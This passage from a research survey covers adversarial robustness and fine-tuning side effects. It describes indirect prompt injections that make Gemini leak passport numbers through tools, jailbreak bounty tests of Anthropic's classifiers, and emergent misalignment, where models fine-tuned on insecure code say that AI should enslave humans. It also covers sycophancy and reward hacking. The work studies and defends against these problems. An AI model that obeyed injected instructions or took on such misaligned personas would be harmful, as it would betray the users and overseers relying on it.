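Classification avoids most of these difficulties because each input has a right answer. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They trained each model on 20,000 examples of one task. The six tasks were detecting spam, judging whether a film review is positive, picking the more helpful of two conversations, picking the more harmless of two conversations, checking whether two passwords match, and saying which of two words is longer.

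In the main threat model, the attacker could add 10 or 25 tokens after the text but could not change the text. The password and word-length tasks are designed so that these added tokens cannot change the right answer. For the other tasks, Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a random sample. They used three attacks: GCG, which needs the model's weights; BEAST, which does not; and a baseline that tries random tokens.

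Larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, however, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million, and on the word-length task, model size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam. High accuracy on unaltered text did not indicate robustness, since even the smallest Pythia model classified at least 98% of unaltered emails correctly.

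*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) also found no clear pattern between size and robustness in reward models, which score a chat model's answers. It reports that the 3-billion-parameter version was generally more robust than the versions with 1 billion and 8 billion.

Attack compute had a much more regular effect than model size. If $p$ is the attack success rate and $C$ the computing power spent on the attack, Howe and colleagues' results roughly follow

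$$\frac{p}{1-p} = 10^{b}\,C^{a},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model, task and attack. Take an invented value of $a = 0.5$. An attacker who spends four times as much doubles the odds of success, so a 1% success rate becomes about 2%. Reaching 50% from 1% means multiplying the odds by 99 and the compute by about 9,800. A low success rate at one budget therefore says little about what a richer attacker could do. Larger models often had a smaller $a$, which means that extra attack compute helped less, but there were exceptions, such as BEAST on spam.

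### Adversarial training for text classifiers

Howe and colleagues then applied adversarial training to the fine-tuned classifiers. In each round, they attacked the current model to produce 200 new examples, added them to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the clean data. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Further training brought it below 5% for models of every size.

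Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarially trained image models lose several points. The narrow threat model may explain the difference. If the attacker can only add tokens at the end, a model can learn to discount a strange ending and still use all the evidence in the rest of the text.

Tests that placed the added tokens elsewhere fit this explanation. When the tokens came 90% of the way through the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness on spam and the smaller ones kept less. When the tokens came at the start, no model resisted reliably. Training against GCG did protect models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack.

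Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training but more total compute, because each round used more. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) measured this using Howe and colleagues' published data for Pythia models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. On the spam task, the compute needed to bring the GCG attack's success rate down to 10% grew as model size to the power 0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times as large therefore needed about four times the compute, but about 60% fewer training examples. The compute needed for this defence was about 0.3% of pretraining compute for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest.

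The true growth may be steeper, because the smaller models trained for more rounds against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which probably inflated the amount of training they needed. The four smallest models shared one training recipe, but four models are too few to settle the question (the interval is −0.37 to 0.87). The choice of training attack also matters. Canale found that GCG succeeded at least 15% of the time against models trained only against random tokens, whatever their size.

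### Does the attacker or the defender gain ground?

Howe and colleagues compared the two sides by asking how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate on a single input, given how much the defender has spent on adversarial training. If $A$ is the attack compute and $D$ the defence compute, a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes means

$$A = c\,D^{s},$$

where $s$ is the slope and $c$ is a constant. At a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute forces the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 for every model size they studied.

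Suppose the slope is 0.5, again an invented value. When the defender doubles their spending, the attacker needs to spend only $2^{0.5} = 1.41$ times as much to keep succeeding 2% of the time. An attacker who also doubles their spending therefore spends 1.41 times what they need, which raises the success rate from 2% to about 2.4% if $a = 0.5$ in the earlier formula. After ten doublings on each side, the rate would be about 10%.

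A slope below 1 means that a defender who increases resources only at the same rate as the attacker will fall behind. Attacking may still take substantial resources, because the defender trains the model once while the attacker has to run the attack on every input.

In these experiments, the attacker's advantage shrank as models got larger. Howe and colleagues project that, if this trend continues, sufficiently large adversarially trained models could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

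That projection extends a trend well beyond the models Howe and colleagues tested, and it assumes that attack methods stay the same. With a more efficient attack, the attacker would need less compute at every model size. The slopes were also worse for the defender when the attack or threat model differed from the one used in training. But Howe and colleagues point out that GCG is an inefficient way to generate training examples, so better training methods could favour the defender.

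### Fine-tuning Gemini to ignore hidden instructions

Chat models that read emails or web pages face indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the data the model retrieves. The model has to tell the user's instructions apart from text that only looks like instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tried to teach Gemini to do this.

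In this threat model, the attacker controls the retrieved text but not the user's request, and does not know the private information in the conversation. An attack succeeds if the model uses one of its tools to send that information to the attacker. A program can check this, so no judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. The same hidden text must also work across many conversations.

Shi and colleagues built the fine-tuning data in three steps:

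1. They generated varied conversations in which the model used tools and had access to invented private information.
2. Automated attacks found hidden instructions that the model obeyed.
3. For each of these cases, they produced a safe response that ignored the hidden instructions and did what the user had asked.

They used this data for supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 2.5 and added adversarial training through reinforcement learning. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The table shows success rates for three automated attacks that adapted to each model. The attacks targeted passport numbers.

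| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that attack success fell by an average of about 47%, meaning 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. The average fall was almost the same for both tools, so the training carried over to a tool it had not covered. But an attacker can choose the best method available, which still worked 94.6% of the time against the calendar tool.

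A static test would have missed this weakness. Shi and colleagues also collected 1,799 attack examples optimised against Gemini 2.0 and ran them unchanged on both models. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Adaptive attacks were sometimes weaker than static ones. In tests of eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, with three attacks each, the adaptive version did worse than the static one in eight of 24 cases, perhaps because of an effect like gradient masking. A careful evaluation therefore needs both kinds of attack.

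Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this fine-tuning, so the table cannot isolate the fine-tuning's effect. Shi and colleagues suspect that the newer model's greater general ability reduced the improvement, because models that follow instructions better can also be better at following malicious ones. The fine-tuning did not obviously harm general ability, since Gemini 2.5 scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard at its launch.

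In the calendar test, it helped far more to add a warning after the retrieved data telling the model not to reveal private information. With the warning, TAP's success rate was 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% on the fine-tuned Gemini 2.5. But the warning could also stop the model from sharing information when the user wants it to, and Shi and colleagues expect it to work less well against multi-step attacks.

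Defences often perform much better in static tests than in adaptive ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed twelve published defences, with attack success rates above 90% for most of them, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

### Fine-tuned safeguard classifiers

A developer can also leave the chat model unchanged and fine-tune a second model to screen its conversations. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do this for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A written "constitution" sets out what is allowed and forbidden, and a language model uses it to generate training examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the original system, which had one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output.

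According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this system cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. Participants in a public bounty programme found one universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most dangerous questions in a subject.

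*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. An "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the request, because an answer can look harmless on its own. A first classifier that needs little compute screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a second one that needs more. In the final version, the first classifier is a linear probe that reuses the chat model's internal features, so it adds almost no compute. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores to decide whether to block.

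Human testers tried to get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a high-risk vulnerability when a single attack worked on more than five of the questions and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
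| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the robustness gain is less certain. Anthropic estimates that the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running a model. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but one tester's attempts are often variations on the same idea. The questions and rewards also changed between some of the tests.

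No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. This is encouraging because human testers adapt to what they see. But Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools. Attacks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less useful. Two attacks on the older system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

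Testing has improved since then. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks on image defences could not be automated. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reported that the company had met its goal of building an internal method that finds at least as many serious weaknesses in its classifiers as all its bounty participants combined. The comparison covered its biological weapons classifiers.

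The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison the older design refused only 0.073% of requests, which makes the drop about a third. The two-stage system refused fewer requests than the final one. These rates count every blocked request, including any that were actually dangerous.

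The low rate also depends on how much the classifiers are supposed to block. Cunningham and colleagues measured it over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, using classifiers with rules about weapons. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, had much broader filters. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" made the system switch to a less capable model.

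In August, Anthropic loosened its biology filters to reduce false alarms, cutting blocks by about 85% (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks in early testing than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic says its safeguards are just as robust. Fewer blocks could come from a better classifier, narrower rules or a higher threshold for blocking. Only a better classifier reduces false alarms without letting through more of the requests that were originally forbidden. Refusal rates are therefore informative only alongside attack results for the same version and rules.

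## What do language models learn from fine-tuning data besides the task?

A language model can learn any trait its fine-tuning examples share, such as a tone, a sentence pattern or a persona, and may then show that trait on prompts unrelated to the task. Several remedies greatly reduce this on standard tests, but with inoculation prompting, the most widely tested remedy, the trait often returns when a prompt resembles the training data.

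### How a trait spreads beyond the task

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered ordinary chat requests in Spanish and capitals too.

The training data fit "always answer in Spanish" and "answer maths problems in Spanish" equally well, so they could not rule out the broader rule. On Waterbirds, the misleading cue was part of the input, and 240 training examples contradicted it. Here the trait is part of the answer and every example has it, so the narrower rule does not achieve a lower loss than the broader one.

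Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, describe the spread in terms of personas, the characters or voices in which a model can answer. The probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is a sum over personas $p$:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_p P(y \mid x, p)\,P(p \mid x).$$

Before fine-tuning, the probability $P(p \mid x)$ that the model adopts persona $p$ depends on the prompt $x$, so a child's question tends to make a teacher persona more likely. If all the training examples share one persona, fine-tuning can make that persona more likely on every prompt. Suppose it raises the probability of a malicious persona on everyday questions from almost zero to 30%, and that this persona gives a harmful answer two thirds of the time. The model then answers 20% of everyday questions harmfully, although no training example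 contained an everyday question.

### Planted correlations under three training methods

In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted misleading patterns in the training data for three fine-tuning methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce good answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses answers labelled individually as good or bad.

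They fine-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on nine datasets, with the pattern in either 10% or 90% of the examples. The table shows how average accuracy on the real task differed between the two levels.

| Task and planted pattern in good answers | SFT, 10% → 90% | DPO, 10% → 90% | KTO, 10% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths: contain a certain common word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
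| Maths: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: contain a certain word | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Document questions: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions: come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Document questions: are always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
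| Instructions: use a three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |
| Instructions: word limit and a special sentence ending | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.9 → 4.2 | 0.1 → 0.2 |
| Instructions: banned word and a special sentence ending | 0.0 → 0.0 | 11.9 → 13.3 | 0.2 → 0.6 |

No method is best on every task. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that DPO and KTO are relatively robust in maths, while SFT is stronger on questions about documents. But most of those gaps already exist with the planted pattern at 10%, so they probably reflect how well each method teaches the task. In maths, SFT's accuracy was higher with more of the planted pattern, by 10.5 points in one case. On document questions, SFT had the largest losses and came last when most of the good answers were "no answer".

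Patterns that only added a word or a date did little harm, since an answer can contain an unnecessary date and still be right. The damaging patterns limited which answers appeared in the fine-tuning data. Scores on two of the instruction tasks were too low for a useful comparison, and DPO's 11.9% came almost entirely from the smallest model.

The training settings also differed. SFT made three passes through the data, while the other methods made one, and its learning rate was four to seven times as high as theirs. DPO and KTO may therefore have held steady partly because they changed the models less. The study also had no runs without a planted pattern, so its results don't measure how much harm the first 10% did.

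### Sentence patterns tied to subjects

A model can also link the grammar of a question to its topic. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025), a model answered "France" to both "Where is Paris located?" and "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless question with the same sequence of parts of speech.

Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on 21,606 factual statements from Wikipedia. Each type of fact, such as a place's country or a book's genre, had its own sentence pattern. They then tested the models with the usual pattern for a fact and with one from another subject. The table gives accuracy for the instruction-tuned models.

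| Wording | 1 billion, usual → borrowed | 7 billion, usual → borrowed | 13 billion, usual → borrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase with new grammar | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

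Borrowing a pattern cut accuracy by about half, and larger models did no better. With the usual pattern, replacing words with antonyms made almost no difference, so the models relied little on what the sentence meant. Replacing them with random words did lower accuracy, so the Paris example is an extreme case.

This result is partly due to the experiment's design. Shaib and colleagues deliberately used vague wording, such as "has a fundamental association with", so that no word would reveal the subject. This left the sentence pattern as the main clue to which fact the statement was about, so a model could reasonably be expected to use it.

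Tests on existing instruction data avoid this problem but give mixed results. OLMo-2-7B's accuracy in judging the sentiment of tweets fell from 85% to 48% when a prompt with another task's sentence pattern replaced a synonym version of the usual prompt. On an inference task, the same change lowered OLMo-2-7B's accuracy from 61% to 46%, but Llama-4-Maverick's only from 84% to 81%. Shaib and colleagues recommend varying the sentence patterns within each subject, which would supply the missing exceptions.

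### Emergent misalignment

The most studied case of an unintended trait is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, while the original rarely did.

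After being fine-tuned on a coding task, GPT-4o was asked eight open questions unrelated to coding, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model judged 20% of its answers misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

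In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training a model to comply with harmful requests. The effect also disappeared when users in the training data explicitly asked for the same insecure code, for example to teach a class about security. Betley and colleagues therefore proposed that the apparent intent behind the answers matters more than the code itself.

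Stopping training early enough to avoid misalignment can leave the model worse at the task. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, misalignment began to rise after about 40 steps, while the model was still improving at the coding task.

### Is it a spurious correlation?

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues treat emergent misalignment as shortcut learning. The dataset's creators specified hidden, malicious flaws, so every example combined a task (writing insecure code) with a persona (someone concealing harm), and fine-tuning cannot separate the two. The educational version of the dataset keeps the task but changes the persona, which would explain why the misalignment disappeared.

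Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens internal features that represent a persona. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a "toxic persona" feature became stronger during training on insecure code and was then active on unrelated questions. Other researchers found a single direction in a model's activations whose removal reduced misalignment. These findings are compatible with the shortcut account. That account explains why the data favour a persona, and the features explain how one persona can affect many topics. Safety training does not seem to cause the misalignment, because Betley and colleagues also found it in a model without such training.

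Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on harmless answers about unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This result is hard to explain with the simple shortcut account. Nobody specified a malicious persona, so the model must have connected odd tastes with bad behaviour through something it had learned earlier.

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational control data were almost never misaligned on the standard questions. But when the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, and GPT-4o showed almost no effect (0.3%). In GPT-4.1, then, the educational framing made the bad behaviour partly dependent on an educational context instead of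 preventing it.

Mixing harmful fine-tuning data with harmless data can hide the resulting misalignment unless a prompt resembles the harmful examples. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model answered "I feel bored on a road trip" safely every time, but gave misaligned answers to "I feel bored on a fishing trip" 8.7% of the time. When they mixed insecure code with ordinary chat data, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even with 90% insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, asking for the answer as a Python string raised the rate to 22.3%.

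### Concept ablation during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues published in 2025, blocks the model from using an unwanted concept while it trains:

1. Find directions in the model's internal activations, using either principal component analysis (PCA) or a sparse autoencoder.
2. Inspect them and pick out those that represent the unwanted concept.
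3. During fine-tuning, remove each chosen direction from the activations. If $h$ is the activation and $d$ a direction of length 1, replace $h$ with $h - (d^\top h)\,d$.
4. Use the finished model without this step.

When the direction representing a concept is removed from a model during fine-tuning, training has to lower the loss without using that concept. Someone has to recognise the concept first, which is difficult when the side effect is unexpected. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also object that removing a direction deletes everything the pretrained model stored along it, including information that may help with the task.

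### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts:

1. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You always speak in Spanish."
2. Add it to every training example that shows the trait.
3. Fine-tune as usual.
4. Leave the instruction out when using the model.

When Tan and colleagues did this with the Spanish answers in capitals, the model almost never used Spanish afterwards but still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so there is less to learn. As in the earlier discussion of simplicity bias, an example's pull on the weights is roughly proportional to $1-p$. If the instruction raises the probability of Spanish from 1% to 95%, the pull towards Spanish falls from 0.99 to 0.05.

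Including the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during fine-tuning almost eliminated emergent misalignment in the models' answers for three datasets, and the models still learned the narrow task. Tan and colleagues suggest that the educational control avoided misalignment for the same reason, since a request for insecure code makes insecure code unsurprising.

The method also works on a conventional spurious correlation. In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to rate restaurant reviews, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive, and then reversed this pattern in the test data. Instructing the model during training to rate such reviews higher worked best, recovering most of the accuracy lost to the pattern. Instructions about the wrong concept worked much worse, so the developer has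 to know what the shortcut is.

Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that most strongly produces the trait before fine-tuning. The strength of this effect predicted an instruction's success well for the restaurant reviews (a correlation of 0.90) and moderately in three other tests (0.57 to 0.69). Some models don't respond to such instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts often failed to produce bad medical advice before fine-tuning, perhaps because the original model refused. Small changes in wording also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

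The main weakness of inoculation is that a prompt can still bring out the trait. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against data that gave it a Hitler persona. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers. Most inoculated models did so in at most 1% of answers when the training instruction was absent, but almost always when it was present. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters. In the insecure-code experiment, even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers.

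Training on a model's own answers helped somewhat. In one test with the original instruction, 11.6% of answers were misaligned after such training, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that similarity in the model's internal state predicted the trait's return better than similarity in the text, so a filter on wording would miss many triggers.

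An alternative is to penalise changes in the model's outputs, which helped against distribution shift. However, in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), such a penalty stopped a model from learning the new rules in a harmless algebra task, whereas inoculation did not prevent the learning.

### GRASP

GRASP, from Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, doesn't require anyone to name the trait. It trains the model twice:

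1. Fine-tune normally with LoRA and save the change $\Delta W$ to each weight matrix.
2. For each $\Delta W$, compute the top singular vectors $u$ and $v$. The matrix $uv^\top$ is the single pattern that accounts for the largest part of the change.
3. Discard the first run and fine-tune again from the pretrained weights. At every step, remove that pattern from the gradient $g$:

$$g \leftarrow g - (u^\top g\,v)\,uv^\top.$$

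The second run can't add to the model's use of the pattern, but whatever pretraining stored there remains.

This removes the right thing only under three assumptions. The trait has to push the weights in the same direction in every example, the task has to be complex enough to spread over many directions, and the trait has to push harder than the task because it is more surprising. If the trait's push has average size $\bar\alpha$ and the task's has total size $m$ spread evenly over $r$ directions, then with enough data the match between $uv^\top$ and the true trait direction is at least about

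$$1 - \frac{2m}{\bar\alpha\sqrt r},$$

where 1 is a perfect match. With $\bar\alpha = 10$, $m = 4$ and $r = 16$, the match is at least 0.8. Removing one of the task's 16 equal directions would cost it at most a quarter of its total size, and with 100 directions only a tenth.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues point out that the guarantee no longer holds when the assumptions fail. The algorithm would still remove the largest pattern, which for a simple task could be the task itself. They advise inspecting the pattern before removing it.

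A test of GRASP used a 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on insecure code. It measured misalignment as the share of coherent answers to general questions that were misaligned, and task performance as how often the model wrote insecure code, as it had been trained to do.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Task performance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
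| CAFT with a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance. None of the 800 answers were misaligned, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4%.

In a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP cut misalignment from 2.7% (roughly 22 answers) to 0.5% (roughly 4). The model followed the style of its medical training data as closely as it did after ordinary fine-tuning, scoring 2.28 out of 5 in both cases.

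The third test used real Reddit posts about personal finance, chosen so that 70% leaned politically right. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of right-leaning answers on unrelated political topics from 33.6% to 47.3%, while fine-tuning with GRASP raised it to 39.7%. The model's financial advice scored 0.99 out of 5 for quality with GRASP and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, both below its score of 1.69 before any fine-tuning.

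The main experiments used general questions without cues from the training data. Given Dubiński and colleagues' results, the obvious next test is to ask a GRASP model the same questions in a coding format.

### Reward models that learn length and style

Developers often train chat models with a reward model, a language model fine-tuned on human preferences to score answers. People tend to prefer longer, well-formatted answers, partly because these are often better, so a reward model can learn to use length and style as substitutes for quality.

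RM-Bench tests this by pairing a correct answer with a wrong one and varying their style. In the hard setting, the wrong answer has the more attractive style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports these accuracies for one reward model before and after two attempts to remove its biases:

| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Corrected by patterning, the paper's method | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
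| Corrected for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

The original model scored below chance on the hard pairs, so style often outweighed correctness. Correcting for length reversed the bias, and the model then scored below chance on the easy pairs instead. Neither correction raised the average score across the three settings.

Removing one substitute can also make a chat model exploit another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that included a length penalty:

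$$\tilde R = R_{\text{RM}} - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

At $\lambda = 4$, the penalty subtracts 12 points from a 300-token answer. Answers became shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither problem occurred without the penalty. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both problems.

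Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot show whether a correction to the reward removed a bias or shifted it elsewhere, because training leads the chat model to produce answers outside that set. None of the 30 papers they surveyed on reducing such biases had the evidence needed to show that a bias was gone. They recommend checking several biases at once in the answers of models optimised against the corrected reward.

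### Consistency training can entrench a shortcut

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts or across repeated attempts, usually by training it on its own outputs. It needs few or no human labels, but it can reinforce any bad habits the model already has.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested seven consistency training methods on models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. In the sycophantic models' training data, users always proposed correct solutions to maths problems, so the models learned the shortcut of confirming whatever the user said.

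| Learned behaviour | Share of runs in which consistency training reduced it |
|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 72% |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 63% |
| Planted link between ambiance and positive reviews | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 25% |

Only sycophancy became systematically worse. Reliance on the planted correlation in restaurant reviews increased as often as it decreased, so the result does not apply to shortcuts in general.

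Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy persists because it is a stable pattern of behavior. The sycophantic models' answers followed a fixed template of praise and agreement, while reward hacking took many forms that new training could disrupt. Training a model on its own most likely answers did not increase sycophancy, but methods that also selected or revised the answers often did.

Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in Llama models without instruction tuning but left it almost unchanged in the instruction-tuned versions. In a few exploratory runs with 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased instead of falling. Africa and Mani advise reducing sycophancy before consistency training, then testing again for misbehaviour afterwards on models of the size that will be deployed.

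## Does reinforcement learning generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

In the best-known comparison, language models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) handled changed tasks much better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Researchers later traced much of the gap to the training data and to when training stopped. SFT has matched RL on some of the same tests when the training data included varied instructions, worked solutions or as many answers as RL uses. However, the best training answers came from models that RL had already improved.

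### Two training signals

SFT shows the model a question $x$ with a reference answer $y^\star$ and lowers $-\ln \pi(y^\star \mid x)$, where $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities. In RL, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training raises the expected reward

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)].$$

GRPO, a common RL algorithm, has the model answer each question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If right answers earn 1, wrong answers earn 0, and 2 of 8 answers are right, the right ones get a weight of +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25, before rescaling. If all 8 are right or all 8 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

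The two signals differ most when a question has several right answers. In a game where players must make 24 from four cards, the cards 1, 1, 4 and 6 allow both 4 × 6 × 1 × 1 and 4 × 6 + 1 − 1. SFT on the first solution makes the second less likely, while RL rewards whichever one the model writes.

### The source of the claim

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used this card game and a navigation task. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, with the same compute for each.

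The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Two further tests changed only the images, showing red cards instead of black ones and other cities instead of New York.

| Change at test time | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
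|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Card colour | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

RL improved every score and SFT lowered every score, but the sizes of these changes need careful interpretation. The two rows on directions count single steps, and with images, neither method completed more than 1% of whole routes under the new rule. The test in new cities has only 18 routes, so its percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 routes.

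The training material also differed between the two methods. SFT used one expert answer per prompt, while RL let the model try again after a program marked an answer wrong. Chu and colleagues found that RL's gain on the changed card values was 6.0 points with ten attempts but only 0.5 points with one. When they ran SFT on transcripts that included mistakes and feedback, accuracy under the new rule still fell.

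RL also depended on the earlier SFT. Without any SFT, the model's answers were too disorganised to score, and after too much SFT, RL could not restore the model's ability to follow the new rule.

### Forgetting during supervised fine-tuning

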